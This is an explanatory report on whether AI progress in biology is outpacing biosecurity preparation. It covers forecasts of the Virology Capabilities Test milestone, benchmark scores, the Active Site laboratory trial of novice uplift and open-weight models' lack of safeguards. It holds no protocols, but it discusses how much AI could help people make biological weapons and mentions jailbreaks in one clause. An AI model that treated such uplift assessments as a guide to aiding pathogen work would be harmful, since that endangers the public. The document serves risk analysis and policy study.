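# Is AI progress in biology outpacing biosecurity preparation?

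## The argument and its parts

Biosecurity is the work of preventing, detecting and containing disease outbreaks, including those people cause by accident or on purpose. Artificial intelligence can help with this work, but it can also help someone cause an outbreak. Researchers use it to study viruses, design proteins and search for drugs. Much of the knowledge used to make a vaccine could also be used to make a weapon, and specialists call such knowledge dual-use. They disagree about how much AI adds to the danger and whether the defences will be ready in time.

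One argument in that debate is that specialists underestimate how fast AI improves at their own work. Grey and Segerie (2025) made this argument in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the risks of AI. A US national commission had concluded that, as of late 2024, AI models did not meaningfully raise the risk of biological weapons beyond what existing information already allowed. Grey and Segerie thought this a poor guide to the future because the models kept improving. They cited a survey in which 46 specialists mostly expected AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments only after 2030. Later testing showed that it already had. They took this to suggest that experts consistently underestimate AI in their own fields, "potentially leaving insufficient time for adequate safety preparations". They also cautioned that biological tests for AI often miss the complications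 of real work, so a high score leaves the actual danger uncertain.

In a few sentences, the argument moves from one forecast to a rule about experts, and from that rule to the conclusion that time is short. Each step needs separate evidence, and some depend on terms from AI testing and biology.

### AI systems in biology and how researchers test them

The argument involves two kinds of AI system. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Biological design tools learn from biological data and predict or propose proteins, genes or whole genomes. Grey and Segerie associate the two with different dangers. Language models mainly lower the knowledge barrier by explaining, planning and troubleshooting, while design tools could let a skilled person make something that nobody could make before.

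*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, treated language models and biological design tools as separate threats and found the research on both to be at an early stage and often speculative. The separation has since become harder to maintain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents, which are language-model systems that carry out multi-step tasks, and reports that they can now operate design tools for a user who types in plain language. It is unclear how much this helps a beginner, since few researchers have studied it.

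Access matters as much as ability. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can block requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It has no such control over copies of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, change and run. A filter on a company's chatbot therefore doesn't prevent misuse of an equally capable open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues report that most biological design tools are open-weight, and cite a survey of 375 tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its research problems how to remove dangerous knowledge from open models so that nobody can easily train it back in.

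Most statements about AI's progress in biology rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI systems, often alongside human experts. Grey and Segerie's example uses the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. Benchmark scores are convenient to forecast because researchers can rerun the same test on each new model. But a benchmark covers a much narrower range of work than a job does. In an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that some models solved mathematical olympiad problems at gold-medal level, while agents completed only 30% of the tasks in a simulated software firm.

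Uplift, or how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet alone, comes closer to what a biosecurity official wants to know. To measure it, researchers set the same task for one group with an AI model and another with only the internet. Such studies are difficult in biology. Bengio and colleagues explain that a study of actual weapons work could break national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, so researchers substitute harmless tasks that call on similar skills. Even these are slow in a wet lab, where people handle living material. In *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, an outside evaluator of AI models, contrasted this with cybersecurity, where a jump in ability is easy to detect.

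Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Many writers treat it as a barrier between reading a protocol and being able to carry it out. An AI system that troubleshoots a failed experiment may supply some of that skill, but it may also give bad advice. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, a US research organisation, found that chatbots often misled the novices in one laboratory study, so those novices lacked reliable advice as well as tacit knowledge.

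### The institutions that prepare

No single body runs biosecurity, and "institutions" in this argument covers at least five groups with different tasks.

Health and security agencies watch for outbreaks and respond to them. The implementation report for the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) describes how the UK divides this work. The UK Health Security Agency leads disease surveillance and the rapid rollout of diagnostics. The Cabinet Office tracks biological threats in real time and tests response plans. The Ministry of Defence develops microbial forensics, which could help trace a pathogen's origin. The health department shares responsibility for medical countermeasures, which are the vaccines, drugs and diagnostics used against an outbreak.

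AI testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, examine models for governments. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology does part of this work. Steph Guerra, now at RAND, built up its capacity to test AI models for national security weaknesses, as she recounts in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). The UK has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab's remit is to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

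Companies that make DNA and RNA to order have a role in biosecurity called synthesis screening, which means checking what a customer orders and who the customer is. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, counts these companies, automated laboratories for hire and desktop synthesis machines as the places where a digital capability becomes a physical one. In October 2026 he complained that a Senate bill on screening had not moved since January. Homeland Security News Wire has since listed a report of new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

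AI companies' safety teams test models before release and monitor how customers use them. Several companies have set capability thresholds and said they will apply stronger safeguards to models that reach them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also bring in outside evaluators and vet some users before giving them access to advanced capabilities.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. Governments can accuse each other of violations before its members, as the UK accused Russia in the year to July 2026. Because treaty bodies deal with the conduct of states, they offer little direct protection against someone working alone with a chatbot.

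### The four claims

For the conclusion to follow in the form that Grey and Segerie gave it, four things have to be true:

1. Specialists err in one direction. They place AI milestones in their own field too late more often than too early.
2. The ability they misjudged bears on real danger.
3. Preparation takes longer than the time left.
4. Institutions time their work by what specialists expect.

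One missed forecast cannot show that forecasters tend to err in one direction. Showing that takes a series of forecasts, including those that overestimated AI. Expertise in biology may also have had little to do with the error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which reports the virology survey, 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments) also placed the milestone too late. In the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, however, the superforecasters predicted the result of a laboratory trial more accurately than the specialists did, and most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak after seeing it. People may underestimate AI on benchmarks but overestimate it in laboratory work. If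 so, the rule that experts underestimate AI would be wrong about laboratory work, which is closer to the danger than benchmarks are.

Sceptics mainly dispute the link between AI's abilities and danger. Panjabi observes that being able to write a protocol for making a pathogen is different from being able to make one, and that AI has not yet removed the physical barriers. Bengio and colleagues report the same view from experts who cite the equipment and regulated materials required and the difficulty of the procedures. But the surveyed specialists' median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic rose fivefold when they assumed that AI had reached the virology milestone.

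The argument assumes that these specialists are reliable about danger but not about AI. This is slightly odd but not contradictory, since a virologist's training covers what it takes to grow a virus, not how fast software improves. Still, the fivefold figure is an opinion about a hypothetical that most of the people who gave it thought was years away.

Whether there is enough time left to prepare depends on the defence, since a software filter and a vaccine factory take very different amounts of time to build. Specialists do not agree that time has run out. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's work on AI and security, told Hindustan Times that the window for building preventive infrastructure "is open now". David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists and policymakers were "unprepared", but granted that there is no scientific consensus on the level of risk. His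 remark is about the current state of the defences, so it could be true whether there are several years left to prepare or none.

The claim about how institutions time their work has the least support. Grey and Segerie state in a separate passage that organisations base deployment decisions on forecasts that underestimate AI progress, and that governance systems assume progress will be gradual. They name no biosecurity institution there that delayed its work because of a forecast, and some institutions have instead acted on test results or fixed dates. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI released models with stronger safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, and Google DeepMind added protections after a model set off an early warning in its own tests. The UK government has medium-term commitments due by 2028 and a vision of national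 resilience by 2030.

Panjabi describes another way to decide when to act, which is to agree on a trigger in advance. In 2023 avian influenza infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the US national security adviser asked whether to alert the president. Panjabi advised him to wait because the surveillance data did not show sustained spread between people, the trigger his team had set. He argues that nobody has set such triggers for AI and biology. If he is right, the lack of triggers could make institutions late even if they never relied on a forecast.

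If AI's new ability is dangerous and preparation takes longer than the time left, the defences will be late whatever anyone predicted. The other two claims, about specialists' errors and institutional timing, offer an explanation for the lateness and a remedy, either better forecasts or a habit of starting before forecasts indicate the need. Where institutions never planned by forecasts, the specialists' mistake did not delay them, and a better forecast would not have made them start sooner.

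### Measuring the gap

Lead time is the time from the decision to build a defence to the day it works. With it, "too little time" becomes a quantity, the margin:

margin = date the capability is widely usable − (date preparation starts + lead time)

The margin is positive if the defence works before the capability it guards against becomes widely usable, and negative if the defence is late. In a hypothetical case where a government begins a four-year programme at the start of 2028 and the capability becomes widely usable at the start of 2031, the margin is minus one year.

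"Widely usable" is the hard part of the definition. A capability becomes widely usable when people well beyond a small circle of experts could put it to practical use, not when a model passes a benchmark. That may happen years after the benchmark if laboratory skill still holds people back, or soon after if it does not and the model is open-weight. Each defence also has its own margin against each capability, so no single figure describes biosecurity as a whole. A large positive margin also has a drawback. In what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, officials who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

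If an institution wants its defence to work on the date that specialists forecast for the capability, it starts one lead time before that date. Under the formula, its margin is then the true date minus the forecast date, so if the capability arrives early, the institution will lack the defence for as long as the capability is ahead of the forecast. Lead time doesn't affect this margin, but it does affect how far the institution can catch up once it notices the mistake, which is much less for a defence that takes a decade than for one that takes months. In the worst case, the capability arrives before work has begun, and an institution that starts that day will be late by the full lead time.

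A gap can also exist without widening. It exists where a margin is negative, and it widens only if margins get worse over time or from one capability to the next. Writers on the subject use both ideas, often without separating them. Grey and Segerie refer to a "persistent gap" between dangerous capabilities and the safety measures for them. The UK government says that technology is evolving faster than traditional policy frameworks can adapt, "creating gaps" in oversight and preparedness. Duncan's *Imperial launches Biosecurity Network of Excellence* describes a conference on the "widening gap" between biological threats and the ability to detect and respond to them.

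Defences can lag behind AI without the gap widening. The delay might stay at two years, or it might shrink from five years to two. Evidence that AI is improving quickly or that governments are slow isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Doing so requires measuring the delay at two or more points in time, using the same definition of "widely usable" each time.

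## The virology milestone that came years early

Grey and Segerie took their example from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study that the Forecasting Research Institute released in July 2025. The researchers asked the 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters when language models would reach certain abilities in biology, and how likely a large human-caused epidemic would be if they did. Most of them expected models to reach the virology milestone after 2030, but according to the institute, OpenAI's model o3 reached it in April 2025.

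### Who answered and what they forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its specialists from the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46 specialists, 78% held doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology. The rest had expertise in one or the other. The superforecasters had earned their records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, which don't require knowledge of biology.

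People who attend a workshop on AI and biosecurity are not a representative sample of biologists. They have probably thought more about AI than the average virologist, which makes the missed forecast more striking. But they may also worry more than average about misuse, which is a reason to treat the study's risk estimates with care.

Respondents answered the survey before o3's decisive result, which the institute dates to April 2025. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test in the same month, so respondents were forecasting scores on a test with no public results for either models or virologists. The institute says that models achieved some of the abilities in the months after the survey.

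The survey set out thirteen scenarios, each describing a capability that language models might gain. In one, AI outperforms the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. In another, it does well on long-form questions about creating a biological threat. Respondents estimated when each scenario would happen, and most of the dates fell between 2030 and 2040. They also estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 if a model had achieved the result in the first quarter of 2026.

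### How the test works

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the organisation built the VCT to measure tacit knowledge. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

SecureBio recruited virologists who had done at least a year of graduate-level research, and nearly six years on average. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions in a double-blind process, and SecureBio then dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, of which 221 contain an image. They cover methods that have both beneficial and harmful uses. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

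The test's questions usually come with a list of statements, and a model has to pick out the correct ones. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one.

Under this rule, a score twice as high need not mean twice the knowledge of virology. Suppose a question has five statements and someone judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. That person gets the whole question right 0.74⁵ of the time, or about 22%. At 85% per statement, the score is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. The five statements and the independence are simplifying assumptions, but the results are close to the real scores of 22.1% for virologists, on average, and 43.8% for o3. On these assumptions, o3 would have judged about eleven more statements in every hundred correctly than the virologists.

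The specialists had some advantages. They could use the internet, and each answered only questions in their stated areas of strength, while o3 took the whole test. When SecureBio compared o3 with each specialist on the same questions, o3 outscored 94% of the specialists.

According to SecureBio, virologists scored poorly on virology questions because each question is based on a consensus of a few virologists, which individual specialists were worse than expected at identifying. Language models were trained on papers, forum posts and patents from the whole field, so they may be well placed to reproduce what a group of experts would agree on. SecureBio also noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and it asked how to measure progress where expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick". If some answers in the key are wrong, a virologist or model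 that answered every question correctly would score less than 100%.

### Matching the best team and beating it

The institute's published summaries describe the milestone in different ways. Its chart shows forecasts of when AI will outperform the best of five teams of virologists, while its text reports that o3 can match a group of top-performing virologists. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* defines the threshold as matching a top team and reports that models had already crossed it.

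Matching the best team is not quite the same as outperforming it. If a model only tied with the best team, the milestone as worded on the chart would not yet have been reached. The lead o3 holds over 94% of the specialists does not settle whether it outperforms a team, because those specialists worked alone. A team should do better than most of its members, especially on this test, because the answer key records what several virologists agreed on and discussion is a good way to find that out. The institute ran a separate study with SecureBio to make the comparison with teams.

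The wording makes little difference to the size of the forecasting error, though, because later models have scored well above o3. The table shows SecureBio's scores for five models and the share of specialists each one outscored.

| Model | VCT score | Specialists outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 43.8% | 94% |
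| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% | all |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% | all |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every specialist who had taken the test. GPT-5.5 was the second, according to SecureBio, which tested a pre-release version. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. If o3 was level with the best team, a model that scored eight points higher than o3 very probably beat that team. Even on the stricter wording, then, AI passed the milestone by about April 2026, roughly four years before most respondents expected.

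Open-weight models have also reached this range. SecureBio revised the test in July 2026, cutting it to 279 questions, with a reference score of 21.1% for specialists. Reflection AI reports that its model Beam scored 52% on the 107 questions without images. That is more than double the specialists' reference score, but it isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's 52.0%, which comes from the original test with images included. Beam isn't an outlier among open models, since seven others scored higher on SecureBio's companion test of molecular biology.

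### What a high score says about danger

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), published the same week as the results, gives the boldest reading of them. It treats the VCT as a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability. It argues that the risk of a deliberate release has been low because only a few hundred people from top virology programmes have the skills, and none of them has wanted to start a pandemic. If language models give the same skills to hundreds of millions of people, it argues, that risk rises "by orders of magnitude".

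The multiplication works only if a chatbot's good answers give a user what a virologist's training would. Someone without training may not know what to ask or may be unable to act on the reply. SecureBio partly concedes the first point, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can bring a beginner to the stage where an expert's advice is needed. That may be true, but the comparison didn't test it, because no beginners took part. The institute's specialists estimated a fivefold increase in risk from a closely related milestone, which is less than one order of magnitude.

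In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the tests that eight AI companies used and rated the VCT well above its two main alternatives, WMDP and LAB-Bench. WMDP is a set of questions that resembles a science quiz. LAB-Bench includes a section called ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols with planted errors, but a real attacker could look up the correct versions. Ho and Berg thought the VCT's difficulty and focus on tacit knowledge gave some credibility to the idea that models could help amateurs.

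Even so, Ho and Berg thought that a model that does badly on such a test probably adds little danger, while one that does well may or may not add much, because benchmarks leave out so much of real work. The VCT, for example, requires neither manual skill nor a well-equipped laboratory. They suspected, though, that sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of manual skill, which virologists do not rank far above the other obstacles. They concluded that the tests they reviewed did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic had still been largely right to tighten its safeguards as a precaution.

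People at SecureBio are hardly more confident. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025) called the VCT "pretty limited" because it consists of single exchanges, whereas someone with a failing experiment would go back and forth with a model for hours. The test could therefore understate what models offer, since a user can press for detail and correct misunderstandings. It could also miss the harm done when a model sticks to a wrong diagnosis. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio and its AI team, wrote in *2025 in Review* (2026) that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk remains an open question.

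### What the risk estimates mean

Specialists' median estimate of the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI had matched the top team on the VCT. Several other AI abilities raised the estimate by similar amounts, and superforecasters gave similar answers. Over a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at a constant annual rate of 0.3% and about 14% at 1.5%.

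Since a model has now reached the milestone, it is tempting to conclude that the risk is 1.5% a year. This doesn't follow. The 0.3% is not an estimate of the risk in a world where AI fails the test. It is an average over both possibilities, so for any one forecaster it should satisfy

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

where p is the chance that AI reaches the milestone by early 2026 and r is the risk if it does not. With p at 10%, r comes to about 0.17%. And p cannot be more than 20%, because at that point the milestone alone would account for the whole 0.3%. A forecaster who held both median views must have thought it fairly unlikely that AI would get there so soon, which fits with the dates that most respondents gave. (Perhaps nobody held exactly this pair of views, since the two medians may come from different people.)

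A forecaster of this kind who learned only that AI had reached the milestone should move to 1.5%. But the early result could mean that AI in general is moving faster than the forecaster believed, in which case 1.5% may be too low. It could also mean that the VCT demands less than the forecaster imagined, so that a model can pass it without the other abilities that would make an epidemic more likely. In that case, 1.5% is too high. Someone who had expected the milestone in the 2030s, along with a decade's worth of other advances, has good reason to consider the second explanation.

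The timing was also different. Respondents imagined a result in early 2026 when they estimated the risk for 2028, but the real result came about a year earlier. That leaves more time for misuse but also for safeguards, which AI companies have since tightened. A 2028 without such an epidemic would be almost no evidence about which estimate was better, because the chance of such a year is 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3% and 98.5% if it is 1.5%.

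The study's most hopeful numbers come from a different scenario, in which the institute asked respondents to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median specialist's estimate was then 1.25% a year. With two kinds of safeguard in place, it fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the 0.4% soon after the 1.5%, so a reader could easily think specialists estimated a drop from 1.5% rather than from 1.25%.

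The safeguards were also demanding. They consisted of mandatory synthesis screening and safeguards on the AI models themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the model safeguards as protection against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and a requirement that frontier models not be open-weight. No such requirement stopped Reflection AI from releasing Beam. Whether Beam counts as a frontier model is debatable, but the 0.4% figure applies to a world in which the strongest models stay on their developers' servers.

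### How far one missed forecast supports a rule

Part of the mistake was not knowing what existing models could already do. By SecureBio's measurements, the first model to beat the median specialist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before anyone published a VCT score. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short announcement of the test, says that public models had overtaken experts "many months before our evaluation could confirm it". SecureBio's own researchers, who were building the test, had not expected this.

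After the test, SecureBio asked some of the participating virologists whether a model that equalled them on such problems would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. It then asked whether they used language models in their work, and all of them said no. This is anecdotal evidence from a few volunteers at a time when habits were changing quickly, but it suggests that specialists might be badly informed about AI in their own field because they don't use it. That does not explain why superforecasters made the same mistake.

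Old information explains only some of the error. Models took about fourteen months to go from matching the median virologist in February 2024 to o3's result in April 2025. A forecaster who believed at the start of 2025 that AI was only just matching the median virologist, but who judged the pace correctly, would have predicted the spring of 2026. Respondents who predicted 2030 or later must have believed that AI was much further behind or would improve much more slowly.

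The forecasters may instead have overestimated virologists. The milestone compares the model's score with the best team's, so anyone who assumed that specialists would get most questions right in their own areas expected a far higher bar than the real one. This is quite likely, since SecureBio was surprised by how poorly individuals did. In that case, some of the five-year error came from overestimating people, and that part would not carry over to a milestone with no human score in it.

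The institute has drawn a narrow lesson and a broad one. A heading in its summary says that experts are underestimating current capabilities. Its forum post, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, says more broadly that experts and superforecasters "significantly underestimate AI progress", which is much closer to the rule Grey and Segerie wanted. The two lessons call for different remedies. Testing models promptly and publishing the results would show experts what models can do today, but a habit of misjudging the pace of progress would persist even if everyone knew the latest scores.

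The study is weaker evidence for the broad lesson than it looks. The 68 forecasters all missed the same event, and may well have done so for the same reasons, so their errors are closer to one observation than to 68. More seriously, the study could not yet have revealed forecasts that were too optimistic about AI. Most of the forecast dates lie between 2030 and 2040, and a forecast of 2034 can't be shown to be too optimistic until 2034 has passed. Any mistake visible in 2025 or 2026 therefore had to be an underestimate of AI progress.

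Besides the VCT result, the institute thinks models have probably also met the scenario on long-form questions about creating a biological threat, which would make two early arrivals among the thirteen abilities. If forecasters were perfectly calibrated and gave each ability an independent 10% chance of arriving this early, two or more would do so 38% of the time. At a 5% chance each, it would happen 14% of the time. But the abilities are not independent, because a single strong model can reach several at once, and this makes clusters of early arrivals more likely. Two early arrivals out of thirteen are reason to suspect that the forecasters expected progress to be too slow, but they are far from enough to establish a general tendency.

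The choice of milestone also matters. SecureBio built the VCT and helped run the comparison with teams, and Donoughe, who directs its AI work, co-wrote the forecasting study. This overlap is not improper, since few other groups could have done the work. But people who write tests for language models need questions that can be written down and marked against a key, and language models are well suited to such tasks. A list of milestones based on test scores will probably lean more towards abilities that arrive early than a list based on what an attacker would have to accomplish.

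Other tests of laboratory troubleshooting from the same period gave less clear results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% on BioLP-Bench, a test of finding errors in biological protocols, against 38.4% for human experts. A few months earlier, AI Frontiers had reported 34% for the same model on the same test, below the experts, so whether o4-mini had overtaken them depended on who ran the test. On ProtocolQA, the best model in the July report, DeepSeek-R1, scored 76.9%, just short of the experts' 79.0%.

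None of these tests can settle the influenza scenario, in which non-experts make a live virus with AI's help, because it depends on what people manage to do in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute later collected forecasts for a laboratory trial, in which AI helped novices less than most forecasters had expected.

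## Laboratory trials in which AI helped less than experts expected

Active Site, a US non-profit that studies how AI affects laboratory biology, ran that trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. Novices with AI completed the main set of tasks about as rarely as novices who had only the internet. Most forecasters had expected AI to make a large difference.

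### How the trial worked

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The models included o3, which had reached the virology milestone that April, and they ran without the filters that usually block dangerous questions about biology, so those filters cannot explain a weak result.

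The researchers set five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The middle three formed a core sequence that resembles making a virus from its genetic code. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could not ask another person for help. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

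The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 AI users did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%).

The results on individual tasks lean the other way. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports the share of each group that succeeded at each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
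|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells comes closest, and AI users also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of AI users and 63% of the others managed it, a statistically significant difference. But comparing only the people who stayed loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because those who dropped out of one group may differ from those who dropped out of the other.

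AI users led on four of the five tasks but trailed on the main measure because it required the same person to succeed at everything. Going by the percentages, about 14 AI users produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four did both. In the other group, about nine produced the virus and 14 assembled the DNA, and five did both. The AI group had slightly more successes on these two tasks (26 against 23), but they were spread over more people.

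Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more AI users than internet users completed the step. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 steps out of 17.) These counts can exaggerate AI's advantage because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has also completed the first five, so an early lead is counted repeatedly. The furthest step each person reached is a better measure. On that measure, the researchers put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

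### What nine successes can rule out

The main result is very imprecise because there were only nine successes across the two groups. AI users succeeded 0.79 times as often as the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Two more successful AI users would have put the AI group ahead.

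The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rate without AI was much lower. At that rate, a trial of this size has only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which is nearly the same as a doubling of the success rate when success is rare.

The trial is much more informative about large effects than small ones. If AI had enabled 27% of novices to complete the core tasks, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. The result is also hard to reconcile with any true rate above 13%. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not enable a quarter of novices to do this work in eight weeks, but poor evidence on whether they somewhat increased a small chance of success. Such an increase could still matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

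Hong and colleagues also fitted a model that combines all five tasks and allows for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32. Both intervals include 1, the value for no effect. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered one. Taken at face value, it makes a modest benefit likely and a large one unlikely.

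*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) used a task that was too easy. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, were asked to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. None had worked in a wet lab. Five could use the internet and o1, an OpenAI model older than o3, while the other five could use only the internet. Three of the AI users succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the others. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about a quarter of the time.

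Romero-Severson and colleagues report totals of four and three after a second attempt, although the successes they describe for the internet group add up to only two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the groups even harder to compare. The researchers treat the study as a pilot and claim only that its results are consistent with AI raising people's practical skill.

A trial is most likely to detect a benefit from AI when about half of the participants would succeed without it. Active Site's cell-growing task came closest to this, with 55% succeeding without AI, and the AI group's lead was clearest on that task.

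### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists to predict the share of each group that would complete the core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts, with the ratio between the two columns added.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
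| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The median forecaster expected five times as many AI users to succeed as actually did. Virologists were furthest off and superforecasters closest, with biosecurity specialists in between. Specialists in biology overestimated AI here but underestimated it on the virology test.

But the virologists' main error was to overestimate beginners. They expected 30% of novices to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual figure, perhaps because people who have done this work for years no longer remember how hard it was at first. Relative to that baseline, they expected less from AI than the superforecasters did. Their median forecast with AI was 1.33 times their median forecast with only the internet, close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core sequence. A ratio of medians gives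 only a rough idea of what individuals believed.

All three ratios also fall inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial refutes none of them. But the forecasts were too high in percentage points, which are the better measure for biosecurity because they show how many more people could do the work. The median forecaster expected AI to add 15 points, the virologists 10 and the superforecasters eight. The observed difference was minus 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from about minus 10 to plus seven, so even the superforecasters' figure lies just outside it.

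The differences between the groups of forecasters are less certain. Virologists gave higher forecasts for AI users than everyone else, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.065). The gap between superforecasters and all the specialists was far from significant (p = 0.24 for AI users and 0.73 for the internet group). When the institute repeatedly resampled its forecasters at random, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples. The superforecasters' advantage is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one event and a small number of people.

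Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. The institute had asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial had been most accurate, none of whom was a virologist, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

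These revisions are small compared with the forecasters' disagreement before the trial, when the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The estimates moved closer together afterwards, but by then the forecasters had also seen each other's answers, which could have had the same effect whatever the trial found. They cut their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus by much more than their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. This makes sense, because the definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, and a deliberate release need not involve a novice.

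The institute also asked how more worrying results would change the risk estimates. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of AI users succeeded, against 5% of the others, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% that specialists in the institute's earlier survey gave for the virology milestone. Half of all beginners completing real laboratory work should be more alarming than a test score, although the two surveys had different respondents and wording.

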